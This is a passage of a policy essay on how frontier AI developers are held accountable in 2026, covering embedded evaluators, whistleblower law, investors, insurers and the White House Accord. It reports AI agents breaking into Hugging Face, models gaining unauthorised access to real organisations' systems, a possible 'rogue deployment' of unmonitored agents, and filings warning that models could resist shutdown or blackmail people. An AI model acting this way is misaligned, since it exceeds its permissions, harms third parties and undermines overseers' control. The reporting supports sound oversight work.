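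Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the study and of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An outside expert can make that case in public, but Anthropic interprets its own policy. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies him as the Responsible Scaling Officer, which makes him one of the two people who decide whether Anthropic's risk assessments are adequate.

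Companies can also limit which evidence evaluators publish. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public evidence it could use in the public one, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main conclusion that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

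Government institutes also depend on the companies' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes its agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had worked with the company before but could not compel it to allow the testing. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the decision had caused concern within the British government. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears there that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

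### The promise of employee-level access

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman then made the same commitment for OpenAI. This access is meant to let evaluators follow a model's development from inside the company and choose what to examine, whereas testers without it see only what the company gives them.

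In difficult negotiations, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, although a source said that Anthropic had become more open. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted content.

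Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo, which has the longest stated term, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine, among other things, whether training encouraged models to work covertly against the company and whether OpenAI would detect it if they did. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than the survey METR had proposed.

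These arrangements give evaluators much less access than employees have. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. None of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, which would be an auditor's main job. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises AI companies signed in September, and does not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The agreements may still produce valuable research, and OpenAI could extend them after the pilots.

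| Evaluator and subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR: OpenAI's July break-in | Six days on site; no access to the main model | OpenAI could redact; METR disclosed important redactions |
| METR: speed of research at Anthropic | About 11 weeks; internal data and interviews | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful |
| METR: embedded at Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No veto; METR can dispute redactions publicly |
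| SecureBio: biological and chemical risks at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo: covert behaviour at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce: OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models and test results for six weeks | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
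| UK AI Security Institute: Claude Mythos 5.1 | None before release | No pre-release findings |

Under one of its conditions, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that there was a gap, but not what the employee had said.

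### Who pays and who chooses

METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. But the companies give it free access to models, which it also uses for its own research. OpenAI covered the model use in METR's Hugging Face investigation, which METR estimated would have cost about $400,000 at OpenAI's normal prices. METR could probably survive without this subsidy, but it couldn't study unreleased models unless the companies gave it access.

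Anthropic has a closer relationship with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a rule that Accenture would break. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire became one of the four evaluators, but Goodfire declined.

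An evaluator can be reliable even if the developer pays it. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but an accountant who signs false accounts can lose the right to practise. No professional body oversees AI evaluators in this way. A firm that gave a developer an overly lenient report might lose the respect of other researchers, but nobody could bar it from doing further evaluations.

Developers also choose their evaluators and can decline to renew an agreement. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over external reviews limits management's choice. OpenAI's evaluators work under short agreements, so they will soon have to negotiate with the company again. Even honest researchers might soften a criticism if they thought it would make them lose the next six months of access. Fixed terms of several years, or an outside body that assigned evaluators to companies, would reduce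 this pressure.

Developers have some reason to be careful about which evaluators they give access to, because an evaluator that holds the secrets of several competing companies is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

Outsiders can also do useful work on their own questions when a company provides data. In a spring 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three research institutions design their own studies of how people use Claude and run them through a tool meant to protect users' privacy. Anthropic conceded that analyses published by AI developers often answer the developers' questions rather than those of outside researchers.

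Evaluators, companies and governments also recruit from one another. METR works with AI companies and also advises the public authorities that oversee them, giving technical help to the European AI Office and serving on California's cybersecurity task force. The Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, by Ziosi and colleagues, lists 18 authors and advisers. Six of them had changed jobs by the time it appeared, including the three who went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Cal OES. Another author works at Transluce.

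The list is a small sample and doesn't show that anyone changed their views to get a job. Moves like these spread knowledge that a new regulator badly needs. But an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and the field has no general rule requiring a waiting period between such jobs.

### Dissent from inside

Employees know things that even an embedded evaluator might miss, and some take their concerns to the public. The Standard reported in *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests the company's alignment methods, made a similar criticism but stayed. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues,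 he put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

People take such warnings seriously because those who give them know the work and have something to lose. But outsiders can seldom see the evidence behind a warning, so the warning alone shows them only what an insider believes.

Speaking up used to be riskier for former employees. In 2024 former OpenAI employee William Saunders told a Senate committee that departing staff stood to lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. That June he and a dozen others from OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, calling for an end to practices that discourage whistleblowing.

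In the most serious recent dispute, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

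OpenAI replied that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. It declined to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The three had addressed an open letter to OpenAI's directors and several internal bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported that the letter urged the company to let in outside monitors and preserve its ability to monitor advanced models.

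Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The researchers may have broken a sensible confidentiality rule, which OpenAI is entitled to enforce. But if Korbak's description is accurate, his former colleagues can't know what they may safely tell an evaluator, which would weaken any evaluation that depends on interviews. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, although with the narrow scope already described.

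### Whom SB 53 protects

California's general whistleblower law already protected employees who report a violation of the law to the authorities or to someone senior. SB 53 gave employees more violations to report by creating new duties for developers. Any employee can now report that a developer has lied about its safety framework, failed to follow it or concealed a critical safety incident, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents can also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law.

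Early drafts of the bill covered contractors, board members and all employees. In December 2025 the San Francisco Public Press traced the narrower coverage to amendments that legislators made between September 2 and 5, in the last weeks before the bill passed. It reported that the final text left most staff unprotected and that concerns generally qualified for protection only after someone had been hurt.

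That criticism is partly too harsh. LawAI points out that every employee is protected when reporting a breach of SB 53, and that safety staff can report a catastrophic danger before any harm occurs if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists. But the act leaves a large gap between those two cases. An engineer who discovered a lawful but reckless practice that might kill 40 people would have no protection under SB 53, because its threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 casualties. The act also doesn't settle who counts as safety staff, which could mean almost anyone who works on information security or only a small team.

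Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He told the Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies, and that the sponsors had tried to balance public safety against protecting trade secrets. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he couldn't recall the details of the late amendments. He called the law bold because it protects people who report unsafe practices that may be legal.

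The Public Press replied that laws for aviation, cars and railways have long done this, for contractors as well as employees. The trade secrets argument also has a weakness, since wider coverage would not have given anyone the right to publish secrets. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Wider coverage would, however, have exposed companies to more investigations and retaliation lawsuits.

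The act offers practical help to the employees it covers. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits it with recognising that staff need a secure way to report concerns and have to know their rights. A large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it, and inform its board of reports and responses every quarter. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for each act of retaliation, a hundredth of the maximum for other violations of SB 53. An employee who sues may recover much more, and the law shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer.

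SB 53 probably would not help Korbak with the reason he says OpenAI gave him. METR is a private nonprofit, and the act does not list outside evaluators among those an employee can safely report to. He says he also warned colleagues for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, and those warnings might give him a stronger claim. He would have to show that he warned someone with the authority to act, and that he reasonably believed the danger was catastrophic or that the company was breaking the law.

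New York relies on an existing state law that protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, which can include a threat to one person. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 that would cover contractors as well as employees. Contractors often test models for weaknesses, but SB 53 doesn't protect them unless a court treats them as employees. It also doesn't protect evaluation organisations, even if a developer retaliates against one for helping a government investigation.

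## Customers, investors, insurers and workers

An employee whose warning goes unanswered can also resign, just as a customer can cancel a contract and a shareholder can sell. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called this response exit and contrasted it with voice, which means trying to change an organisation by complaining, negotiating or voting. Exit is quick, takes less effort than voice and needs nobody's cooperation, but the organisation learns less from it about what went wrong. Hirschman also noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so an organisation in decline can lose its best critics.

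Under Bovens's definition, exit alone puts pressure on a developer but does not hold it accountable. Voice counts as accountability if the developer has to answer and the other party can act on the answer, as when a contract allows a bank to demand test results and cancel if they are bad.

### What customers ask for

Many business customers send a supplier a standard security questionnaire before they sign a contract. It covers matters such as data storage, staff access and past breaches, and customers write the important answers into the contract. The contract may also make the supplier pay for certain losses. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares to the public discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without an upper limit.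 Such promises give the developer a strong reason to prevent the harms they cover, but indemnities in software contracts usually cover matters like copyright claims and data breaches.

Large customers have the most leverage. Anthropic gets a large part of its revenue from a few of them, including SpaceX and Microsoft, and warns that losing even one could hurt it, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But both companies also sell Anthropic computing power and develop competing models, so safety is only one of their concerns.

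App stores come closer to being a forum. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended filing for a share sale, warns that Apple and Google could remove its apps for breaking their rules, including content rules. The stores have written standards and can impose a serious penalty, but they judge what an app does on a phone and have no say over how a developer trains or tests its models. Google also competes with xAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that makes Grok.

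Evidence that customers punish developers for safety incidents is hard to find. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, slow by its own standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to disappointing models, concerns about data retention and strong competition from OpenAI. During the same months, as Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. thezvi doesn't list either incident as a cause of the slowdown, and thinks OpenAI gained ground.

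Customers evidently did not leave either company in large numbers. But nobody knows how fast the companies would have grown without the incidents, so some customers may have left because of them.

A consumer boycott combines exit with voice, because the organisers can say what would bring them back. The company does not have to respond, though, and a boycott over safety would have to be very large to stand out from quarterly changes of this size.

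### What investors learn from a prospectus

A company that offers shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including a list of the main risks to the business. The company's directors and senior officers sign the statement, and investors can sue if it contains a material falsehood or omission. This liability encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, since a risk they have disclosed is harder to sue over. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access* notes that such disclosures both warn investors and protect the company.

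SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, went public in June, and Anthropic followed on November 19. OpenAI has been preparing to list. Alphabet's share price reflects so many businesses that it is a poor measure of what investors think of Google DeepMind's safety record.

In its filing, SpaceX admits that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carry heightened risks, including exploitative imagery and misinformation. It discloses investigations into allegations that people used its products to create sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. It also says regulators have cut off its access to certain markets before. The company has set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, according to the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026). This reserve is more informative than the warnings,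 because a company has no reason to set aside that much money for a remote possibility.

Outsiders found gaps in SpaceX's disclosures. SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, complained to the SEC that SpaceX's IPO filing did not mention the departure of most of xAI's co-founders in February and March. The group argued that SpaceX should have considered whether xAI had lost value as a result, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). SOC owned no SpaceX shares, and the SEC declined to comment. An open letter covered by WIRED asked for a public safety and governance plan if xAI was still developing frontier models. Its signatories said xAI had fallen behind the industry in publishing detailed safety frameworks. Both groups could voice their concerns, but neither could oblige SpaceX to answer.

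Anthropic devotes 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risks. It warns that models could resist being shut down or blackmail people to stay running, and that AI-led research could pass hidden flaws on to later models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. thezvi nevertheless found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. The newsletter The State of AI had predicted that the filing would test the company. It argued that Anthropic had long been able to talk about existential risk with little downside, because doing so set it apart from competitors, but that its directors would now have to sign what it said.

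Securities law requires a company to tell investors what matters to their investment, but does not require that the risks be acceptable to anyone else. A developer can therefore warn that its product might cause a catastrophe and then sell shares to fund it, much as it can comply with SB 53 by being honest about a dangerous plan.

Despite the warnings, investors reportedly ordered six times as many shares as Anthropic was selling, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The shares closed their first day 17% above the $83 offer price, even though American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

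This doesn't mean that investors thought a catastrophe was unlikely. thezvi points out that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. Investors gain nothing by preparing for that outcome, so we can't expect the share price to reflect it. They can, however, price the losses described by an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, who treats rogue AI as an operational risk that could lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers.

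Shareholders also have little formal say. Anthropic's founders jointly control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. Alphabet's founders can also outvote all other shareholders. A dissatisfied investor can sell their shares to someone else, but the company keeps the money it has raised. A lower share price would mainly hurt the developer later, when it wanted to raise more capital or pay staff in shares.

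### What insurers will and won't cover

An insurer that agrees to pay for a loss has a reason to find out how likely that loss is. It can question a company, test its system, charge more if the company is careless, or refuse cover until the company fixes a fault. The insurer is therefore a forum, much as a demanding customer is, while the company is applying for insurance or renewing it.

Many insurers have instead tried to avoid AI risks. Verisk, whose insurance services arm drafts standard policy wording, has written three exclusions for generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. The broadest removes general liability coverage for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. Bloomberg Law reported that insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions of this kind across 49 states by mid-2026, though the number of filings doesn't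 show how many policies contain an exclusion. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still don't mention AI and that this could lead to disputes after a loss.

The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. A company that loses its insurance cover might use AI less, or it might insist on a contract that makes the developer pay for any damage. Such a contract would give the developer a reason to make the model safer.

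Developers have trouble insuring themselves too. They hold ordinary liability and cyber policies, but the coverage is small compared with what they might owe. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to insure against a catastrophic AI incident.

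Specialist insurers often run simulations to estimate a system's error rate before they offer a policy, which Hindustan Times calls a de facto audit. A former Anthropic employee co-founded one of these insurers, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has backing from the Lloyd's of London market. Such tests suit errors like a customer-service agent occasionally promising the wrong refund, but they are much less useful for rare disasters, because insurers have no record of past losses from which to estimate the probability.

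Some insurance policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the buyer can't explain. Read strictly, the black-box exclusion could apply to any frontier model, since Bloomberg Law quotes Anthropic as conceding that developers can't fully control what a model does.

The AI insurance market may grow. Cyber insurance developed in a similar way, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Older policies covered cyberattacks without mentioning them, then insurers excluded them, and eventually a separate market emerged. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposes four government measures to build a strong AI insurance market in the United States. He is mainly concerned that a lack of cover will slow the use of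 AI. An insurance market designed to speed up adoption might demand less of developers than one designed to prevent harm.

Anthropic discloses that its directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when somebody sues the people who run a company, is becoming more expensive. This price signal already reaches the board, but the increase may have as much to do with the company's stock market listing as with the safety of its models.

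### Researchers who can leave

Few people know how to train a frontier model, so losing them harms a developer. SpaceX tells investors that a tight labour market has already made it harder to recruit engineers, especially for AI, and that it has lost new employees to competitors before it benefited from training them. Thezvi calculates that Anthropic, with about 5,300 employees, made more than $6.6 million in revenue per employee over the year to September. A developer with so few staff for its revenue can't easily ignore a threat by its best researchers to resign.

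However, resignations often don't reveal what the company did wrong. When most of xAI's co-founders left, Elon Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", which left unclear whether they had objected to its safety practices, its management or something else. Jacob Coxon gave his reasons publicly when he left Anthropic in September, a few weeks before it filed its prospectus, combining exit with voice. Evan Hubinger endorsed the criticism but stayed. Hirschman's analysis suggests that Hubinger's choice may do more for safety inside the company, provided that managers listen, because a developer will hear fewer objections to its next release if its most worried employees have all resigned.

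A researcher who leaves for a competitor also takes valuable knowledge. Their departure may punish one developer and speed up another, with no overall gain in safety. Someone who objects to the pace of the whole industry can't solve that problem by changing employers.

Unusually, Anthropic gives its employees votes on certain matters through special shares. Each employee's votes are almost entirely proportional to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This could help cautious employees, but it could also help colleagues who want to move faster. Employees who own shares benefit when the company grows, as do the charities that have been pledged shares.

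### Hidden risks and people outside the contract

Customers can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes good code, but they can't find out whether it would deceive its developer during training or help an expert make a weapon after a clever series of prompts. Even METR needed weeks inside Anthropic to study a single question. Buyers who can't tell a careful developer from a careless one have no reason to pay more for the careful one's product, so the cost of its precautions puts it at a disadvantage.

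Better information would help customers protect themselves, but it would give them little reason to protect others. The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have bought anything from the developer. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in the tests that led to the break-in to its systems. A customer who gets a cheap and capable model has little financial reason to refuse it because of a small risk to strangers, even if the total expected harm is far greater than the customer's benefit. Economists call such harm to third parties an externality, and it is one of the standard arguments for regulation.

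Anthropic warns investors that a serious incident involving any developer's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. If so, a careless developer bears only part of the damage it causes, and a careful one may suffer for a competitor's mistake. Developers therefore have much more reason to want higher standards for every developer than to pay for higher standards on their own.

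### Capital that depends on speed

Investors and suppliers also reward developers for moving quickly. Anthropic has committed to large payments for the computing power it needs to train models and serve customers. Estimates of the total vary with what they include. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite up to $517 billion for agreements made in the eleven months to August 2026, while thezvi, after reading the prospectus, puts the total at roughly $800 billion. The SpaceX figures and the dates of the Amazon contract below come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and the rest from a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes.

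| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029; about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity |
| Google | $111 billion | Due regardless of usage |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036; due regardless of usage |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | Until 2033 and 2034 |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | Due regardless of usage |

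Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, but many of its own costs are fixed, so if it delayed a model it would lose sales and still have to pay for the chips. The company warns that if it grows more slowly than it expects, it could run short of cash and face a higher risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. At full capacity, the SpaceX contract alone would take more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter, which was $5.6 billion.

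Despite these contracts, Anthropic could afford to hold back a model for several months. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and expected to receive another $79.4 billion from the share sale. The greater pressure against a pause probably comes from its valuation of about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, which makes sense only if revenue keeps growing very fast. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its competitors unless its models learn to improve their successors, and that the company won't slow down alone.

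On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise has some value, because shareholders who bought after hearing it have little reason to complain if he keeps it. But Amodei and his colleagues decide how much confidence is enough, and they must do so while competitors release new models.

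SpaceX has made a similar bet. In the first three months of 2026, it put $7.7 billion, about three-quarters of its capital spending, into AI, although its AI business had an operating loss of almost $2.5 billion. It also has long-term, non-cancellable contracts with cloud providers.

### Do markets discipline developers better than regulators?

A reasonable argument for relying on private parties is that insurers and large customers have their own money at stake, can change their demands faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and can require tests before anything goes wrong. Regulators, meanwhile, have not yet announced a penalty under the new frontier AI laws.

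Yet the largest safety-related costs in the companies' filings come from the law. SpaceX has a litigation reserve because people can sue, and it lost markets because of government action. Insurance also depends on the law, because a developer needs liability cover only for harm that a court could make it pay for. If legislators reduced developers' liability, insurers would have less reason to inspect them. Markets can pass on the cost of legal accountability, and may do so before a case reaches court, but there is little sign in 2026 that they would discipline developers much without it.

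Private discipline is most promising for frequent, moderate losses, such as those from an agent that makes unauthorised payments. The customer notices the damage, the insurer can estimate how often it happens, and a $50 million policy may well cover it. An insurer can refuse cover until it has tested a system, whereas California's emergency office has no power to demand such a test. But a rich company can avoid this scrutiny by going without insurance. SpaceX doesn't usually insure its rockets or satellites, and it tells investors that it relies on its own funds to cover losses and liabilities from cyberattacks.

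## Elections, legislatures and bargains with governments

AI developers can't easily ignore a president, a Senate committee or a large number of angry voters. Political accountability has no fixed standard, so politicians may object to anything the public dislikes, even if it was legal. The process usually starts when an event draws attention. Officials summon the company's executives or send them questions, and the executives explain themselves in public. The result is a promise, a new law or no further action.

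### Questions from Congress

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On July 29 its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Senators Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, and Bernie Moreno, a Republican. He told reporters that they had discussed the hack "a little bit" but that it wasn't the focus, according to CNA's *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI might have hacked other systems, he replied, "I mean there could be, yeah," but did not say whether the company was looking for them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*. His meetings with lawmakers were private, so voters could not judge the questions or his answers.

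The questions became more formal in September, when Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour. He asked for documents and for answers to 16 questions by October 1, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) described separate requests from lawmakers of both parties. Hawley's letter comes close to what Bovens means by accountability, because a forum asked OpenAI about specific past conduct and expected it to give reasons. But the letter is only a request, and if the answers are poor, the committee has to decide whether to issue a legally binding subpoena.

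OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, responded to the pressure by calling for mandatory national rules, including testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting. He may well mean it, but OpenAI also has an obvious reason to shift attention from questions about a past failure to future laws.

Some lawmakers wanted to legislate straight away. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add rules on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bill already covered internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*). Congress was still considering it in late October. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made the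 House's earlier proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". President Trump opposed a federal law, and the companies made him a promise instead.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine lists four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

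1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment, and that stop it from hacking into systems;
2. an internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

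The accord is a political bargain, but it relies almost entirely on other kinds of accountability. Managers, outside experts and directors do the checking and report to the company's own board. Neither the government nor the public has a right to see these reports under any of the four layers.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to police themselves, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company that breaks its promise faces political and reputational pressure but no penalty, according to Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*. The signatories wrote that it may make sense "over time" to turn the measures into law. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Meta's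 chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters the accord was a start and the companies might do more.

Critics thought the accord's wording was too vague. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. NEPM noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps. Anthropic and OpenAI had internal safety staff and outside evaluators before they signed, so the accord may change less for them than for xAI, which critics had accused of falling behind the industry on safety frameworks.

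On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about February 1, 2027. Its leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and federal personnel office head Scott Kupor. The FTC is investigating some of the companies that signed the accord, so Ferguson is helping to lead a cooperative programme with companies that his agency may later have to sue. This could give him leverage or make him reluctant to upset the arrangement.

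The accord originally had no timetable. On December 3 members of the task force met the companies and agreed on some dates, according to CNA (2026):

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place; "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

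These dates make the promises easier to check, because on New Year's Day a journalist or a senator can ask each company to name its auditor. But a company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract, and the date for the board committee is only an aim. Four weeks is also very little time to find a competent firm with no other ties to the company, whereas Illinois law gives developers until 2028 to start their audits.

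The companies also agreed to meet regularly and set common standards. That could improve their controls, but Crowell & Moring warns that it may create problems under competition law. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits alleging that the companies coordinated to slow AI development.

### A different bargain in June

The administration had taken another approach in June, when it offered to examine new models itself before release. Under Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA and other agencies assess models with a classified test. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners,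 and can work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out any compulsory licence.

Even this mild plan nearly failed. The White House invited several companies' leaders to a signing ceremony on May 21 but cancelled it about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's worry that a voluntary review would become a licensing system and slow American companies down. The final order provided for 30 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), down from 90 in the drafts.

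Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that a 90-day wait is a real drawback in a fast race, and that officials who help choose trusted partners can favour some businesses. They still supported the order because, without a settled process, the government would get access through back channels on terms that changed from case to case.

| | June order | September accord |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | A model's hacking ability before release | A company's controls during training and deployment |
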